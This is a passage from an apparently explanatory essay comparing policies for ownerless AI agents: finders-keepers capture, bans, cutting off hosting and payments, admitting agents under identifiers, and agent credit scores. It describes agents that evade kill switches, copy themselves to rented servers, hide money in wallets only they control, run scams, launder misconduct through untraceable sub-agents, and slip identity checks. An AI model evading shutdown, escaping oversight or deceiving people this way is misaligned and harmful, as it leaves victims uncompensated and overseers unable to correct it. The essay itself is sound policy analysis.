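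This works only if someone can trace Orphan, Inc. to Parent. For untraceable agents, Fagan proposes first possession, the rule that gives a wild elk to whoever captures it. The first person to gain control of an agent's code would own it, pay its taxes and answer for what it does. He compares such an agent to a banknote on a restaurant floor, which the finder can usually keep, rather than a wallet, which the restaurant holds for a while because its owner may come back for it.

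Fagan's answer also depends on where the agent is running. If only one firm uses the servers, he would give the agent to that firm, since it probably started there. If the agent runs on a big cloud service like Amazon's, he would let anyone compete for it, because Amazon has no more reason than anyone else to improve it.

Fagan argues that a finders-keepers rule wouldn't discourage creators from building agents if the loss is a real accident that they never considered. Suppose an agent is worth 100 to its creator and costs 91 to build. If she expects a 10% chance of losing it, it is worth only 90 to her and she doesn't build it. But if she never considered losing it, she values it at 100 and builds it, even if a finder could keep it.

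That is right for the first few losses, but creators will start to expect losses once they hear of other people's agents going astray. The rule may still do some good then. If a label costing 5 would make the agent traceable and remove the risk, the agent is worth 95 to her after she pays for the label. That is more than 91, so she builds it with the label.

When capturing an agent costs more than it is worth, Fagan would have the government or a charity add a bounty. If the agent hacks or runs scams, the bounty could also go to whoever destroys it. Fagan doesn't want the state to own untraceable agents automatically, because it would gain nothing until somebody secured them, and without rivals it would have little reason to hurry.

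The finder's liability is a serious problem for this plan. Someone will capture an agent for money only if

value of the agent + bounty > cost of capture + liability that comes with it

Suppose Ruth's newsletter gains $90 a month and a buyer would pay two years of that gain, or $2,160, for it. If capturing it costs $1,500, a finder makes $660 and needs no bounty. If capture costs $3,000, the finder needs a bounty of more than $840 to make a profit. But if the shopkeeper's $10,000 claim comes with the newsletter, even a finder with capture costs of $1,500 needs a bounty of more than $9,340.

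Freeing finders from old claims would solve that, but the shopkeeper would get nothing from the new owner. As a compromise, the finder could keep enough to cover her costs and a small reward, with the rest of the agent's value going to its victims. With a $200 reward, the shopkeeper would get $460 of her $10,000. The main benefit of capture is therefore that someone is responsible for the agent's next false story.

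Other objections concern how capture would work. Nobody can feasibly work out a well-protected private key, although Fagan treats decryption as a matter of expertise and computing power. Capturing one copy of an agent also doesn't secure the others. Fagan's preferred proof of capture is access to the decrypted code. Breaking in to get it is currently a crime in the United States, and he suggests changing the law to permit it. That would be risky, because an intruder could break into a company's agent and claim he thought it had no owner, perhaps after removing its label. If bounties were generous, some people would release agents in order to capture them.

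### Banning ownerless agents

Hu and Fangting compare the options for dealing with ownerless agents to the ways societies have treated stray and wild animals. Societies punish people who abandon pets, let hunters keep what they catch, keep invasive species out and protect some animals, such as America's wild mustangs. Governments could ban ownerless agents, shut them out of the economy or let well-behaved ones keep operating.

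One option is to ban fully autonomous agents before any lose their owners. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue that the risks to people grow as users hand over more control, and they are most concerned about risks to human life. If nobody built fully autonomous agents, far fewer agents could keep running without an owner. But a ban would target autonomy rather than missing owners, so it would also stop a company from running a fully autonomous agent that it takes full responsibility for, and it might not cover the newsletter, which follows a fairly simple routine.

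If ownerless agents were banned, there would be no owner to punish for breaking the ban. In November, Euronews' *Beyond rogue AI, new 'sovereign agents' could evade every kill switch* (2026) covered a report warning that such agents could also threaten national security. If the report is right about the kill switches, a ban would do little to stop agents that are already running.

A country could do more about the people who release these agents. Until an agent is released, there is a person to prosecute, and Dean Ball writes in Hyperdimensional that some people planning deliberate releases are wealthy, so they have something to lose. Ball opposes a general ban but thinks people may one day regard such releases as crimes or "at least grave sins". Just as a country can fine someone for abandoning a dog without killing every stray, it could punish release and still tolerate the agents that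 already exist.

Ball objects that a general ban would deny agents honest work and so push them into crime. He compares it to the War on Drugs, which made the drug trade more harmful in many ways. Some invented figures help show when he would be right. An ownerless agent can earn $90 a month honestly or $200 from scams, and the authorities catch 5% of scammers each month. The average scammer lasts 20 months and makes $4,000. If honest agents are allowed to stay, an honest one passes that total in its 45th month, so an agent planning far ahead does better by staying honest. If a ban leads the authorities to catch honest agents at the same rate as scammers, an honest agent also lasts 20 months on average and makes only $1,800, so scams pay better.

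A much stricter ban could work, provided other countries enforced it too, although a weak ban could be worse than none. If the authorities caught half of all ownerless agents every month, the average scam agent would make $400 and the average honest agent $180. Launching either would cost $500, so nobody would release one for profit.

Ball thinks self-sovereign agents are inevitable whatever governments do, and he doubts that restricting open-weight models would help. A commenter on his essay called it "outrageous" for people at AI companies to keep saying that such agents are inevitable. But Ball also says there might be comparatively few of them or a vast number, depending partly on the incentives people create. A ban could therefore reduce the number, even if it never reaches zero.

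### Cutting them off

A government could make it hard for these agents to buy what they need instead of punishing them. In its strictest form, this policy would require hosting companies to know who is responsible for every agent they run, payment companies to refuse agents that have no responsible person, and makers of connected machinery to let only agents with a responsible person operate it. Hu and Fangting call this "quarantine rather than culling" and consider it the natural response when nobody can shut an agent down.

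Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe an identification system for agents, based on a workshop of 25 people from universities, AI companies, regulators and industry. To get an identifier, an agent would have to register with a third party and name the person or organisation it acts for. Other businesses could ask the registry for details when a transaction was risky. An ownerless agent couldn't register, but checking is optional under the plan, so a shop that didn't care could still sell to an ownerless agent.

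Hadfield and colleagues want stricter checks for activities like opening a bank account, renting AI chips or making biological materials. They also discuss limits on what agents can pay for, and procedures for freezing the accounts of rogue agents. They worry most that very tight limits would drive agents to cryptocurrency, which needs no identity check. As a first step, they suggest that AI companies train models to refuse cryptocurrency unless a human explicitly tells them to use it. That would help with agents running on a company's model, but not with agents running on an open-weight model that someone has retrained.

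Cutting off hosting has a similar weakness. An agent can steal computing power or move to a host that doesn't vet its customers. Fagan notes that American law generally makes a host liable only if it knowingly helps with something illegal, which gives hosts little reason to check for such agents. Large hosts could probably check fairly cheaply if they had to, since they already know who pays their bigger bills. An agent that needs a lot of computing power would have fewer places to run than one that fits on a single rented server.

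Under this policy, the newsletter's host would ask for a responsible person, get no answer and close the account. The subscribers would lose a mostly harmless service, but the newsletter would stop publishing false stories about the shopkeeper.

### Letting the law-abiding ones in

Ball would give each ownerless agent a permanent identifier, like an American's Social Security number. Agents that committed crimes would go on a blacklist and lose access to the legitimate economy, and the authorities would freeze their assets. The rest could trade, but they would face limits on buying land and houses and on operating physical equipment, because he doesn't want agents to buy up his street and bulldoze it.

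He hopes that people and agents could then benefit each other, much as trees make oxygen for us while keeping themselves alive. An agent whose only goal is to keep running might work for very little money. Salib and Goldstein (2026) favor admission for a more ambitious reason, to keep the peace between humans and AI.

Ball's argument has a weakness that follows partly from his own assumptions. He expects fierce competition to push pay for online odd jobs down to subsistence level, and he says crime has high margins, at least sometimes. Suppose the agent in the earlier example, which can earn $90 a month honestly, could make $1,000 a month from scams instead of $200. The average scammer would then make $20,000 before getting caught, and an honest agent would need more than 18 years to earn that much. Admission would do little to keep such an agent honest unless the authorities caught scammers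 much faster.

A blacklist also works only if agents can't discard their identities. Hadfield and colleagues point out that agents can split, copy themselves and merge, so an identifier would have to track which agents each one came from. Fagan raises a related objection to giving agents legal personality. A registered agent could keep its own record clean by creating untraceable agents to break the rules for it and secretly send it the money, as a human tax evader could.

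Ball considers attaching the identifier to a model instead of a single agent, which would make punishment harder to escape. If one agent committed a crime, every self-sovereign agent running on the same model would go on the blacklist. He thinks this might lead the AI systems that do research at AI companies to make their successors better behaved. He admits that the threshold would have to be higher than one crime. It would have to be much higher, because if 10,000 agents share a model and each has a 0.1% chance of committing a crime in a given year, the chance that at least one does is over 99.99%. Somebody could also retrain an open-weight model slightly and present it as a new one.

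Nobody has built the identification system that admission depends on. Ball doubts that the US government could build it, since Americans distrust federal identity schemes, and suggests that a company or nonprofit that doesn't exist yet might do better. He would still protect anonymous speech. That would limit how much privacy people lose under such a system, but it would also make the system less useful against an agent that only publishes.

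### A credit record for agents

Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, proposes another way to prevent misconduct by agents that have no owner. P.A. Lopez founded the AI Rights Institute, which campaigns for legal and economic rules for autonomous AI. California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the break-in at Hugging Face, which Lopez observes was possible because the agents had an owner. A bill that two US senators announced in October would likewise hold companies liable when their agents hack into other people's systems. Neither such lawsuits nor the bill would help with an agent like Lopez's hypothetical Lucy, which moves its money to a wallet only it controls and copies itself to a rented server. Lopez says that nobody has documented such an agent yet, but that no technical obstacle prevents one.

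Lopez proposes an "AI credit system". The AI Rights Institute's *What We Believe and What We Don't Believe* explains the reasoning. People behave partly because a bad reputation makes it harder to get a job, a loan or insurance. An agent needs computing power to run, so if its access depended on its record, it would have a reason to protect that record. Hosts that served malicious agents could also be liable for the damage, but the institute says host liability alone "pushes the problem underground", because it gives the agent no reason to behave.

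The institute is building such a system, called RNWY, so it isn't a neutral judge of whether one is needed. Each agent gets an identity it can't transfer from its wallet and a score whose calculation anyone can see. The institute presents a long history as the one thing a bad actor can't fake quickly. That is a sensible answer to the five-cent fake ratings on Ethereum, but a patient swindler could open a thousand accounts today and wait. Someone could also sell the wallet's private key despite the ban on transfers, and the good record would go with it.

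Credit checks for agents already exist. According to theCUBE Research's *The Agent Economy Is Building Itself a Credit Bureau*, the credit bureau Experian launched a registry in April that continuously scores agents on their behaviour. But Experian ties each agent to a verified consumer, so if an agent cheats a shop, the shop knows there is a person behind it. Lucy has no such person. It might lose its server over a bad score, but that wouldn't compensate anyone it had cheated.

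Two readers who commented on the institute's page raised a different concern, that reputation systems can become coercive if the wrong people control them or if low scores lead to permanent exclusion. This could also harm people, because if hosts relied on the scores, a false accusation could take down an agent that somebody's livelihood depended on.

### Comparing the three

| | Ban | Cut off | Admit |
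|---|---|---|---|
| What happens to the newsletter? | It must close once the authorities notice it | Its host or payment company drops it | It can continue under its own identifier |
| What happens to an agent that runs scams? | It was illegal already | It has to steal computing or find a careless host | It goes on a blacklist, if anyone can identify it |
| Who has to do the work? | Police and courts, in many countries | Hosts, payment companies and makers of machinery | Whoever runs the registry, plus every business that checks it |
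| What can the shopkeeper collect? | Whatever the authorities can seize | Whatever a company can freeze and a court releases | The same, or more if the agent had to carry insurance |
| What would make it fail? | Weak enforcement that catches honest agents as often as scammers | Hosts and currencies outside the system | Crime that pays much better than honest work |

The three policies differ less in practice than they seem to. A ban would mostly work through the companies that host agents, since there is no owner to arrest, and so would Ball's blacklist. All three therefore depend on companies checking whom they serve, and Ball agrees that nobody should be able to rent large amounts of computing anonymously. The policies differ mainly in how they treat an agent that has no owner and has done nothing wrong.

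For many of those agents, Fagan's approach could be combined with a cut-off. Before closing the newsletter's account, the host could give 90 days' notice and tell the subscribers. One of them might offer to take over the newsletter, and a court could approve the transfer, which would avoid legalising break-ins. If the host had access to the program and the mailing list, the new owner wouldn't need the old key to run the newsletter, though she couldn't spend the $1,100 without it. She would then be responsible for checking the stories. If nobody wanted the job, that would be a good reason to let the newsletter close.

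Lucy couldn't change hands like this if its keys were in an enclave and its copies ran on several hosts. Keeping it out of the economy might drive it to crime, but letting it in would mean trusting an agent that nobody can correct, based on a good record that it might have bought.
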